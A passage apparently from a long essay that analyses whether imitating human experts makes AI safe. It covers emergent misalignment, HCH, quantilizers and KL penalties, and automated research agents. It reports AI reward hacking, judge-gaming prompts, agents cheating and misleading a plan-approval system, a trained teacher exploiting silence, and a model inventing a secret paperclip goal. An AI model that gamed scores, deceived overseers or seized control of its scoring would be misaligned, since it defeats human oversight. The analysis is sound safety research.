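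They reply that an imitator has no reason to interpret its output this way by default, because its training data is better explained as the work of humans on Earth. Somebody could set up the story deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose user told it to destroy humanity. But the imitator would then be copying a human author who doesn't know how to conquer the world. They compare this to somebody writing such a story in an online document whose words also go to an internet terminal, where they would have little effect even if the character wins in the story.

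The first part of this reply is weaker than it used to be, because a model trained on today's web has seen a great deal of AI text, and an AI really is writing the model's output. The part about human authors is still a reason to think conquest unlikely, provided the model doesn't plan better than the authors it learned from. It gives less assurance against smaller disasters. Any competent novelist could write a scene in which a rogue AI switches off a furnace alarm, and if the imitator controls the furnace, writing that command would switch off the real alarm.

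Experiments since then have shown that a little training can change which character a model plays. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The trained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. It did this about 20 percent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write it.

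In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined models with this problem and linked a pattern of internal activity to a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made bad answers more common, and weakening it made them less common. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely repaired the model.

Text about AI can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models from scratch on different amounts of writing about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about aligned AI cut the rate from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training as an assistant reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

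These models were answering test questions as an AI assistant, which differs from predicting a particular scientist, and none of the experiments involved a takeover attempt. But the insecure code result is a worrying precedent for a laboratory that trains on a dozen people's files. If one of the scientists sometimes invented a reading and hid it from her colleagues, the imitator might learn not only how often she did this but also to deceive people in other situations.

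## Teams of simulated experts running faster than people

One faithful copy of a scientist, working at human speed, would be about as useful as a second scientist. Under the proposal, a laboratory could achieve much more by running many copies at high speed and organising them to combine their work.

If 1,000 copies of a simulated expert run at 50 times human speed, they do 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. But a copy that spends the whole year on one problem does only 50 years of work on it, and the other 999 can speed this up only if the problem splits into parts that they can work on at the same time.

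Physical experiments reduce the gain from running faster. Suppose a ten-year project consists of two years of furnace runs and eight years of reading, thinking and writing. Copies running at 50 times human speed cut the eight years to about two months, but the furnace runs still take two years, so the project finishes about 4.6 times sooner. Research on AI safety suits the proposal better because most of its experiments run on computers, although training a model still takes time.

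In the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread, Cohen said he might be persuaded that 1,000 copies, rather than 7 billion, would be enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He also wondered whether ten copies could earn enough to pay for rapid growth. If the number doubled every six months, ten copies would become 1,000 in a little over three years and 7 billion in about 15. Dai objected that a reckless competitor could build an AI that needs less computing power, use it profitably for jobs that don't require modelling people, and start doubling too.

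### Rare acts and shared mistakes

Running more copies also multiplies the chances for something to go wrong. Suppose a real researcher would commit some disastrous act, such as sabotaging the furnace controls, once in a million working years. Over 50,000 researcher-years, the expected number of such acts is 0.05, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e<sup>−0.05</sup> ≈ 4.9%.

After ten years at this pace, the chance reaches 39 percent. To keep the yearly chance below one in a thousand, the laboratory would need people who do this less than once in 50 million working years. Nobody can check that from a record of a dozen careers.

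The calculation assumes that the copies act independently. If all 1,000 copies of one person received the same email and reacted identically, there would be fewer separate occasions for the act. The yearly chance of it could fall to about 1 in 20,000, but if it happened, all 1,000 copies would do it at the same time.

Shared habits also make copies poor at checking each other. Suppose the scientist misses one flaw in ten when she reviews a plan. Five reviewers who make independent mistakes would all miss a given flaw only once in 100,000 cases. But if half of her misses come from something she never learned, her copies won't know it either, and 5 percent of flaws will get past any number of them.

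A team with copies of all twelve scientists would do better. Cohen's design allows for this by labelling each household's records, so the operator can choose whom to imitate. How much it helps depends on whether the copies differ from each other as much as the people do. In the survey experiments, they differed less.

### A managed team and a tree of questions

Cohen imagined organising the copies much like a company, in a flexible hierarchy. Intelligent managers would move computing power between copies and change how the copies communicate.

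When the system is unsure, real people step in, but the copies run so fast that Cohen thought these people might have time to review only the last hundred or so actions. Dai said, and Cohen agreed, that the system would then act like a person who loses her memory between steps but can read her notes. Cohen pointed out that one step can be a large piece of a program. Dai also asked whether the simulated managers would know that their staff were imitations. If they did, they would probably suspect that they were imitations too, and no real manager has been in that situation.

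Christiano proposed a different arrangement in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Each simulated Hugh can therefore consult further simulated Hughs. HCH is a recursive abbreviation of the title.

If every Hugh passes his question on, nobody does any work. One commenter described a strategy that avoids this, in which Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the others into smaller ones. Asked whether an alloy will last ten years in a turbine, he might ask one copy how fast it oxidises and another how hot the blade gets. Each copy answers its question or splits it further, and answers go back to whichever copy asked. Copies in different branches don't talk to each other, so they may solve the same small problem thousands of times.

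Another commenter asked what a tree could achieve if it had ten levels and each copy could think for one day and ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could roughly go from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, at least if copies could also send each other pointers. He admitted that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

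This tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days of thinking, or 4.4 million working years at 250 days a year. If every copy sends all its questions at once, the longest chain is ten days of thinking, which takes less than five hours at 50 times human speed. But the disastrous act that a researcher commits once in a million working years would happen about four times, on average, for every question put to the tree.

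HCH can also have more than one solution if questions can lead back to themselves. For example, an answer that brainwashed Hugh into repeating it would fit the definition. Christiano agreed that such solutions would have to be ruled out. Making every question smaller than the one it came from would prevent these loops.

A real system would replace the perfect machine with a predictor's guess at what Hugh would say after consulting the same system. Christiano noted that this version can't be more capable than the predictor, and guessed that it would be less capable. Cohen was concerned about training. If the real person always works at the top of the tree, the system gets no further examples of the jobs lower down, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager. The developers would have to plan which of those jobs to give the person, whereas Cohen's own system would request help wherever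 it expected to learn enough from the answer.

### How small departures grow

A copy in a managed team may work for a very long time, so a change in its behaviour can last. At 50 times human speed, it gets through 12,500 working days in a year. If each day brings a one-in-10,000 chance of a lasting change that the real person would not have undergone, the chance of at least one such change within the year is 71 percent. A copy in the tree stops after a day, and the next one starts fresh. Developers can also record how a person responds to many one-day tasks, whereas recording the same number of month-long tasks would take far more of her time.

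In the tree, mistakes spread through the answers instead. If one answer in a million contains a flaw that would ruin any answer built on it, ten levels contain about 1,100 flawed answers. Each flaw reaches the top only if every reader in between misses it.

| Share of flaws each reader misses | Expected flaws reaching the final answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.00001 |
| 5% | 0.000002 |

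Each level has ten times as many answers as the one above it, so readers have to catch more than 90% of flaws to stop the lower levels from adding the most risk. The readers are all copies of the same person, which makes flaws harder to catch.

Yudkowsky has challenged Christiano about inexact copies. Yudkowsky accepts that an exact copy would have only the properties of the person, and he would mostly trust a copy that was exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent. But he thinks a copy that is only good enough to pass as human could have any harmful property that people can't detect. Christiano's broader plan makes this concern more pressing, because developers would train a new model to imitate a team of copies, build a larger team from that model, and repeat.

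In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a team sends a quadrillion messages, and a hostile predictor can corrupt the result through any one of a billion of them. The predictor has to misassign only one-millionth of the total probability to have a good chance of succeeding. By his estimate, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against this predictor takes about seven million comparisons with a real person who thinks for a day each time, or 28,000 working years.

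Christiano thought better mathematics could probably reduce this to a small, fixed number of comparisons per bad predictor. He agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said his plan didn't rely on it. He hoped to have smarter AI systems inspect weaker ones, and to ensure that an inaccurate copy would be less competent but still safe. This depends on methods of inspection, so the safety no longer comes from imitation alone.

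### Plans that no member would write

Yudkowsky also argued that good people don't necessarily make a good organisation. Someone can follow rules for moving symbols around without knowing what the symbols do, and a large group could run a dangerous program this way. In a tree where each person sees one small question for one day, there may be nobody who can tell that this is happening.

Christiano replied that bad aims come from particular pressures towards some result. He wanted to start with weak systems that weren't under such pressure and combine them without adding any. He accepted that well-meaning members could still end up carrying out a harmful search together. He hoped that experiments on simple tasks would show how well people can divide up intellectual work.

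A team can do something dangerous even when each member does ordinary work. Suppose a manager in the laboratory's team wants a furnace test finished by Friday. She asks one copy which safety checks take longest, a second which kinds of test are exempt from them, and a third to write a request for an exempt test. Each copy responds reasonably, but the laboratory ends up running a dangerous test without the usual checks. A real scientist planning the whole test herself might have stopped. A copy that sees the whole plan could stop too, so the managed team has an advantage if somebody gives one member the job of reviewing the whole plan.

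If the copies are exact, they produce this plan just as often as 1,000 real duplicates of the scientist would. But no such group has ever existed, so nobody has recorded how one behaves.

### The strong Turing test argument

There is an argument that large organisations of this kind could be provably safe. It assumes that for every person there is a possible machine that passes a very strong Turing test. No detector made of people and computers, with up to 10<sup>35</sup> calculations at its disposal, could tell the two apart from their outputs, even by comparing many copies of both over a year. The argument then has four steps:

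1. Replace one powerful official, such as the US president, with the matching machine.
2. If this made a detectable difference to the world, the rest of the world would itself be a detector, which contradicts the assumption.
3. Repeat until machines hold every position of power. The world's prospects are then the same as under human government.
4. Now choose a goal, imagine the best possible team of up to 10 billion people for achieving it, and replace them in the same way. The result would achieve the goal as well as any human government could.

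Step 2 covers only differences that a detector can find. As with any test for rare acts, reliably detecting a once-in-a-million-years catastrophe would require watching the whole world for about three million years. In step 3, the undetected differences add up. If each replacement can raise the chance of catastrophe by one in a million without detection, a thousand replacements can raise it by 0.1 percentage points, and after a million the argument gives no guarantee.

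The assumption is also only that the right machine exists. Suppose someone builds a machine that behaves exactly like the president until it reads a secret 256-bit password. The definition excludes this machine, because a detector that happened to have the password could expose it. But a tester without the password could not guess it, since 10<sup>35</sup> calculations are far too few to try 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities.

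In step 4, the ideal team's members don't have to be real people, so there may be no records to train on. The replacement steps also keep everyone at human speed, so they don't show what changes when an organisation runs 50 times faster. Steps 1 to 3 do work if the machines are exact copies, but they only repeat, for many people, the earlier argument that replacing a person with an exact copy leaves every probability unchanged.

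### AI research teams in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have already built teams of AI "experts", but the members are general-purpose language models given job descriptions, not human imitators in the sense used here. In *VERITAS* (2026), a system for testing hypotheses about medical images, each agent's instructions consist of a title, an area of expertise, a goal and a role. The principal investigator agent's goal is to "perform research that maximizes scientific impact". Nobody trained this agent on a particular investigator's records, and its instructions give it something to maximise, which imitating human experts was meant to avoid.

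Such teams can do useful work. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes one with a principal investigator, several specialists and a critic that looked for errors. The team designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments). In laboratory tests, some bound to newer variants of the virus. Much of the skill came from specialised protein software, including AlphaFold-Multimer, which the agents used to evaluate their designs.

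Most of these teams have a fixed structure. In the simulated cosmology laboratory of *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a principal investigator reads a summary of the work and chooses whether to hold a group meeting, meet one student or assign a task. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes Co-Scientist, in which separate agents propose, criticise, rank and refine ideas. The survey warns against confusing repeated improvement of a hypothesis with improvement of the organisation itself. Cohen's managers would be able to improve the organisation.

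People still supervise the work, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026). In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a scientist chooses the hypothesis for each round, with the help of audit agents that answer questions about everything the system has done.

More time doesn't necessarily produce better research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments. It could also delegate work to other agents. The original authors reviewed the agent's two papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

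The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. They started with ideas similar to the authors' but abandoned them after small tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded to its criticism mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

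The study is limited because it covers only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems. The study suggests that counting researcher-years overstates what the laboratory would achieve if its members give up on good ideas too early. A faithful copy of a persistent scientist might not have this weakness.

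AI teams do much better when a computer can score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that remove ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, from small language models. The agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours.

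The best methods improved scores on all ten problems, including on a test the agents never saw, and they still worked on larger models. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

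The agents also tended to think alike. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach, as did 95 percent on power-seeking. The agents had read the same literature and each other's results, so these figures don't show how alike copies working separately would be. The similarity didn't stop them from improving their scores, but it would be a problem in a team whose members were supposed to find each other's mistakes.

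Monitoring found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that approved its plans. At the same rate, a million attempts would include about 24,000 such cases. Nobody measured how often the 28 people would have cheated, so we can't tell from this figure whether a faithful copy of a person would be more honest.

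### Whether people could check the work

A team that produces 50,000 researcher-years of work in a year would overwhelm its reviewers. If a person needs one week to check each researcher-year, the laboratory would need about 1,000 full-time reviewers, as many as there are copies. It could instead check only a sample, but it would then have to trust the rest.

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. He thinks both are easier in some areas than in others. The easiest is research that aims to raise a number, as in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments. Normal science is harder, but reviewers can still repeat an experiment or check a proof. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, where people mainly have to judge an argument by thinking about it, and where he considers humanity's record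 of reaching agreement much weaker.

Carlsmith would therefore start by automating the empirical work and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. That is sensible, but some ways of checking may not be good enough. He doubts, for example, that AI help would let ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways the effort could fail even when reviewers approve of everything they see. Individual results may contain systematic errors that nobody detects, or people may combine the results wrongly and conclude that a dangerous AI is safe. The paper considers splitting a difficult task into parts that are easier to supervise as one remedy. This resembles Christiano's tree and would need a reliable way to combine the answers.

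AI reviewers could take over some of the checking, but the study by Kirgis and colleagues doesn't show whether they can recognise good research. Both papers in the study were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The AI reviewers found many of the flaws the human experts found, but listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints.

Carlsmith adds that an AI with its own aims might sabotage its research or hold back good work it could have done. A faithful copy of an honest scientist wouldn't do either, so the laboratory could decide whether to trust the research partly by checking how faithful the copy is. It could give the scientist and her copy the same new problems and have reviewers compare the results without knowing who wrote which. But Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work. The laboratory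 may therefore have the least material for training and testing its imitator in the field where supporters most want to use it.

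## Adding optimisation to an imitator

A faithful imitator writes bad plans as often as the scientists it imitates, and it can't make discoveries that depend on methods they would never use. A laboratory that can measure its results can do better by scoring each alloy's strength and favouring whatever scores well, whether or not a person would have thought of it. For example, the chess program Leela learned from the results of games against itself, and it plays far better than the people whom Maia imitates.

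AI companies have the same reason to go beyond prediction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that a plain text predictor can already serve as a rudimentary assistant. One team put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant into the prompt, and the model continued in the same manner. Companies now train the predictor further with reinforcement learning.

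But a score usually captures only part of what people want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working system in which a change to the prompt raised the share of explanations that passed a judge's check from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before. An imitator that isn't optimised for a score can't fail in this way, so the laboratory takes on a new risk when it adds scoring to improve performance. The severity of the failure depends on how strongly the laboratory selects for high scores.

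### Picking the best of several plans

The mildest method is best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the imitator unchanged. The imitator writes *n* plans independently, a program scores them, and the laboratory uses the one with the highest score.

Suppose the imitator has probability *p* of writing a catastrophic plan. Best-of-*n* can return one only if at least one of the *n* drafts is catastrophic, and the chance of that is

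1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> ≤ *np*.

If each draft has a one-in-a-million chance *p* of being catastrophic and the imitator writes 100 drafts, the risk of selecting a catastrophic one is at most about one in 10,000, even if the scorer ranks catastrophic plans above all others. With a million drafts, that risk can reach 63 percent. If the scorer ranks catastrophic plans last, selection reduces the risk below *p*.

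The same limit holds for each individual plan. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probabilities when no two plans have the same score. Let *F* be the chance that a random draft scores no higher than plan *y*, and *F*<sup>−</sup> the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-*n* returns *y* with probability *F*<sup>n</sup> − (*F*<sup>−</sup>)<sup>n</sup>. Since *F* − *F*<sup>−</sup> is the probability that a random draft is *y*, best-of-*n* returns *y* with at most *n* times that probability.

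They also prove that log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which many papers had used as the exact KL divergence from best-of-*n* to the original model, is only an upper bound. When a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as *n* increases.

Best-of-*n* sampling makes any act at most *n* times as likely as it is under the imitator. For rare acts, this is a much stronger guarantee than the limit on KL divergence. Best-of-1,000 stays within 5.9 nats of the imitator and raises a one-in-a-million risk to at most one in 1,000. A policy bound only by the 5.9-nat limit could commit the same act about 48 percent of the time.

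The benefit of extra drafts grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a simple model in which draft quality follows a bell curve. With a perfect scorer, the best of *n* drafts is on average at most √(2 log *n*) standard deviations better than a typical one. Going from 100 drafts to 10,000 improves the result from about 2.5 to about 3.9 standard deviations above average, but makes the limit on risk 100 times looser.

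With an imperfect scorer, extra drafts can make the result worse. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains an invented strength measurement that earns it the top score. The highest-scoring of 10 drafts will be one of these about 1 percent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 63 percent of the time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how true quality can rise with stronger selection and then fall. It also describes cases where quality only rises, only falls, or falls before it rises. As a remedy, it develops a way of hedging that balances the score against staying close to the original model.

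### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a related method called a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the plans in some base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. The base distribution might be the plans a human could write, each weighted by how likely the human is to write it. With *q* equal to 1, the quantilizer is a plain imitator. As *q* approaches zero, it comes to pick only the highest-scoring plan the human had any chance of writing.

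For *q* = 1%, the laboratory could have its imitator write 10,000 plans and then choose at random among the best 100. Each plan becomes at most 100 times (1/*q*) as likely as before, so the expected harm from any kind of plan grows by at most the same factor. A one-in-a-million risk, for example, becomes at most one in 10,000. Best-of-100 has the same limit, but on the bell curve the quantilizer's plans average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for best-of-100. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm can guarantee a better result.

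MIRI illustrates the appeal of quantilizers with an AI that has to reduce cancer rates. Giving people some other fatal illness might score well, but hardly any human would propose it, so a quantilizer would hardly ever choose it. An AI that accepts any good enough result might build a second AI that maximises the score. A quantilizer would avoid this as long as people rarely do it. That condition was easier to meet in 2015 than it is now for a laboratory that imitates AI researchers, because they build optimisers for a living.

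Taylor's guarantee also depends on the kind of mistake in the score. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee holds when the score leaves out harms but not benefits. If the omitted harms lower the human's true result by an average of *k* points, the quantilizer's true result is at least its score minus *k*/*q*.

When the score can miss unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Suppose half of the scientist's plans each do 1,000 points of good and the other half each do 1,000 points of harm, all hidden from the score. Her plans do no net harm on average, so copying her looks safe. But if the score ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with *q* at 50 percent or below chooses only harmful plans.

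Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel but earned points for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised its score learned to lean over and fall. The quantilizers did better than score-maximising agents in all three tasks. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at *q* = 1%.

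These quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best-scoring human demonstrations, and Carey notes that such a network only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem. The hopping robot had 3,835 demonstrations, so at *q* = 1% the network had about 38 to learn from. A laboratory might have so few projects by its scientists that the best 1 percent would not include even one.

### Where both limits fail

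The factors of *n* and 1/*q* apply only when the laboratory makes one selection per project. If it picks the best of 10 drafts for each of forty pages, every page multiplies the limit by ten, and the limit for the whole plan becomes 10<sup>40</sup>, which is too high to rule anything out. MIRI mentions that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Selecting in stages is still tempting because, as Beirami and colleagues note, choosing block by block generally achieves a similar balance of score and KL divergence with a tenth as many drafts.

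Both limits also depend on the imitator's probabilities, not the scientist's. If she would never falsify a safety record, selecting among a perfect imitator's plans would never produce a falsified one either. But if her imitator falsifies a record once in 1,000 plans, best-of-100 can do so about 9.5 percent of the time, and a quantilizer at *q* = 1% up to 10 percent of the time. Selection can therefore magnify copying errors that might have been tolerable in the imitator alone.

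### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the imitator's parameters, whereas best-of-*n* only chooses among drafts the imitator has written. In practice, best-of-*n* therefore can't return an act with a probability of one in a trillion. Wahi points out that changing the parameters can make the model perform such an act routinely.

Developers usually limit this with a KL penalty. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

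average score − β × KL(π, base policy).

A larger β keeps the model closer to the imitator. Beirami and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the best policy's probability for each output *y* is the imitator's probability multiplied by e<sup>r(y)/β</sup>, where *r*(*y*) is the score, and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose ordinary plans all score 0.5, while a dangerous plan scores 1 and has a one-in-a-million probability under the imitator. The choice of β then decides almost everything:

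| β | Boost to the dangerous plan relative to the others | Its probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148 times | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 0.02 | 72 billion times | over 99.99% |

Halving β squares the boost. If the laboratory scores forty pages separately and adds up the scores, a plan that gains half a point on every page gets the one-page boost raised to the fortieth power. So a penalty that looks strict for one page can be very weak for a whole project. The exact solution never produces anything to which the imitator gives zero probability, but this excludes very little, because a language model gives almost every output some probability.

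### Staying close to the imitator but not to the person

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that the penalty can fail to keep the new policy close to a trusted person when the base policy is only a copy of that person. Training keeps KL(person, copy) small and the penalty keeps KL(new policy, copy) small, but KL(new policy, person) can still be infinite.

Their main theorem says that this gap is large in unfamiliar situations. It concerns an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, in which each extra bit of a program's length halves its starting weight. Let *E* be an event that has never happened before, such as the project reaching its millionth page. Once *E* happens, there is a policy that scores as close to the maximum as anyone likes and whose KL divergence from the imitator, over the entire rest of its life, is less than about

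*d* + *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*v*ξ) bits.

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, *U* is the scoring rule, *v* is the score to beat, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far, and *d* is a fixed amount of code for searching through plans. One bit is about 0.69 nats. If the four terms add up to Δ, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the scientists. Write a second program that does exactly the same until *E* happens, and then switches to a high-scoring plan. The second program is at most Δ bits longer.
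2. Until *E* happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no record of the scientists' work can favour one over the other. The second keeps at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the first.
3. The same is true for every program on the list, so the altered programs together hold at least a 2<sup>−Δ</sup> share of the total weight.
4. After *E*, the imitator therefore gives the high-scoring plan at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the probability that the plan's own policy gives it. A policy that follows the plan every time is at most Δ bits away.

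With Δ at 30 bits, the imitator itself might follow the plan only about once in a billion times. But an agent that gets more reward by following the plan can do so every time, which adds about 21 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator. It can also imitate the scientists perfectly until *E* happens and keep its whole KL allowance for afterwards.

Nobody has calculated Δ for a real task, and it could be much larger than 30. But a developer who watches the average divergence per word would probably overlook even 1,000 bits, which come to about 0.0007 nats per word over a project of a million words.

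More training data would normally bring the imitator closer to the scientists, but it doesn't change the bound directly. It only means that events already in the data are no longer new, and other new events always remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the millionth and billionth pages are both easy to describe. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that their enormous datasets don't contain.

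Limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two policies' probabilities for any set of outcomes. A limit of 1 percent would let an agent move almost 1 percent of its probability to the highest-scoring plan, however unlikely that plan was, even if the imitator were perfect.

The theorem shows what a KL penalty permits, but not that reinforcement learning would find the dangerous policy. It also assumes an imitator that considers every program, which no neural network does. The result matters only if near-maximal scores are bad. Cohen and colleagues argue that they are for an agent acting in the real world over a long time, because the surest way to keep its score high might be to take control of the scoring. Their argument is less convincing for a model that writes one page,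 gets a score and stops.

### The teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. They had it play both a teacher and a student in conversation. They trained the teacher further with reinforcement learning and used the original model as the student. After each of the student's replies, a separate program rated how positive the wording was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its score. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or fragments of words).

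The researchers had trouble with the usual penalty per token. When the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, the score outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty, the teacher learned nothing. So they designed a network that could not exceed a KL budget set for the whole conversation, and gradually raised that budget during training. Three teachers had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10 nats, but the researchers discarded one of those four because it had learned much less than the others.

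The teachers learned to send empty messages, which tended to produce empty replies from the student. The rating program treated these replies as neutral and scored them at 0.5. The first few empty messages used many nats, but the pattern was so simple that the original model then assigned a high probability to its continuing, and further empty messages used almost none. The teachers with 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and therefore more points. The teachers with 10 nats could do only part of this, but used most of their nats on it.

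GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and 10-nat teacher | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| Original model and 20-nat teacher | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

The margins of error were about 2 to 5 percentage points. When conversations were twice as long but the total budget was the same, the 20-nat teachers were silent more often, and the 10-nat teachers were silent about as often as in the shorter conversations. The behaviour was no closer to the original even though the divergence per token had halved.

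A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student making remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the 10-nat teachers were probably further from real human conversation than from the model that imitates it. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't count such conversations.

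The result is bad rather than dangerous, as they say. It supports the claims that an imitator leaves some probability on simple, unhuman behaviour and that reinforcement learning can exploit it. It doesn't test the claim that the highest-scoring behaviour is usually simple, since silence happened to be both simple and highest-scoring. A laboratory could see the same thing if it rewarded its imitator for every page without an error and the imitator learned to produce blank pages.

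### Penalising distance from a cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but replacing the base policy with the cautious imitator that asks the person when its models of her disagree. As long as the true model is among those it retains, this imitator is never more likely to take an action without asking than she is to take it. This repairs the argument, because lowering the base policy's probabilities can only increase a policy's KL divergence from it. Any policy within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. If she would never sabotage a furnace, no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator will either.

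They summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent can no longer exploit acts that the imitator has merely failed to rule out.

The repair has drawbacks. Every policy might be far from the cautious imitator, as in the extreme case where its models agree on nothing, so the agent has to be able to decline to act and ask the person for help. Nobody knows how to run a good approximation of the cautious imitator at the scale of a large language model. Using several trained models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

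The repair also guards much better against acts the scientist would never commit than against acts she would rarely commit. An agent whose KL divergence from her true distribution is 10 nats could still commit an act about 76 percent of the time, even if her probability of committing it is one in a million. A quantilizer at *q* = 1% would limit the probability of the same act to one in 10,000 if it sampled from her true distribution. For acts that decent people almost never commit, limiting how much each probability can grow seems a better goal than limiting KL divergence.

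### How human-like the models of 2026 remain

The leading language models may still have a human-like character, even though reinforcement learning has moved them away from pure imitation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, argue that text prediction teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, a person using an AI assistant is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. In a shorter statement of the idea, the *persona selection model*, Anthropic says that human-like behaviour is the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

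Some of the evidence comes from odd things assistants write. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone trained for such behaviour directly, and think it comes from the human characters in the training text.

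Evidence from inside the models also suggests that later training reuses much of what the model learned about people. Researchers can break down a model's internal activity into patterns that correspond to ideas such as secrecy or sarcasm. Tools built to find these patterns before the later training usually still work after it. When researchers strengthen a pattern that is active when the model reads about a sarcastic person, the Assistant becomes sarcastic too.

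But a character drawn from the training text doesn't have to be human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that training rewarded that goal. They think the model was filling in the goal an AI with a secret would have.

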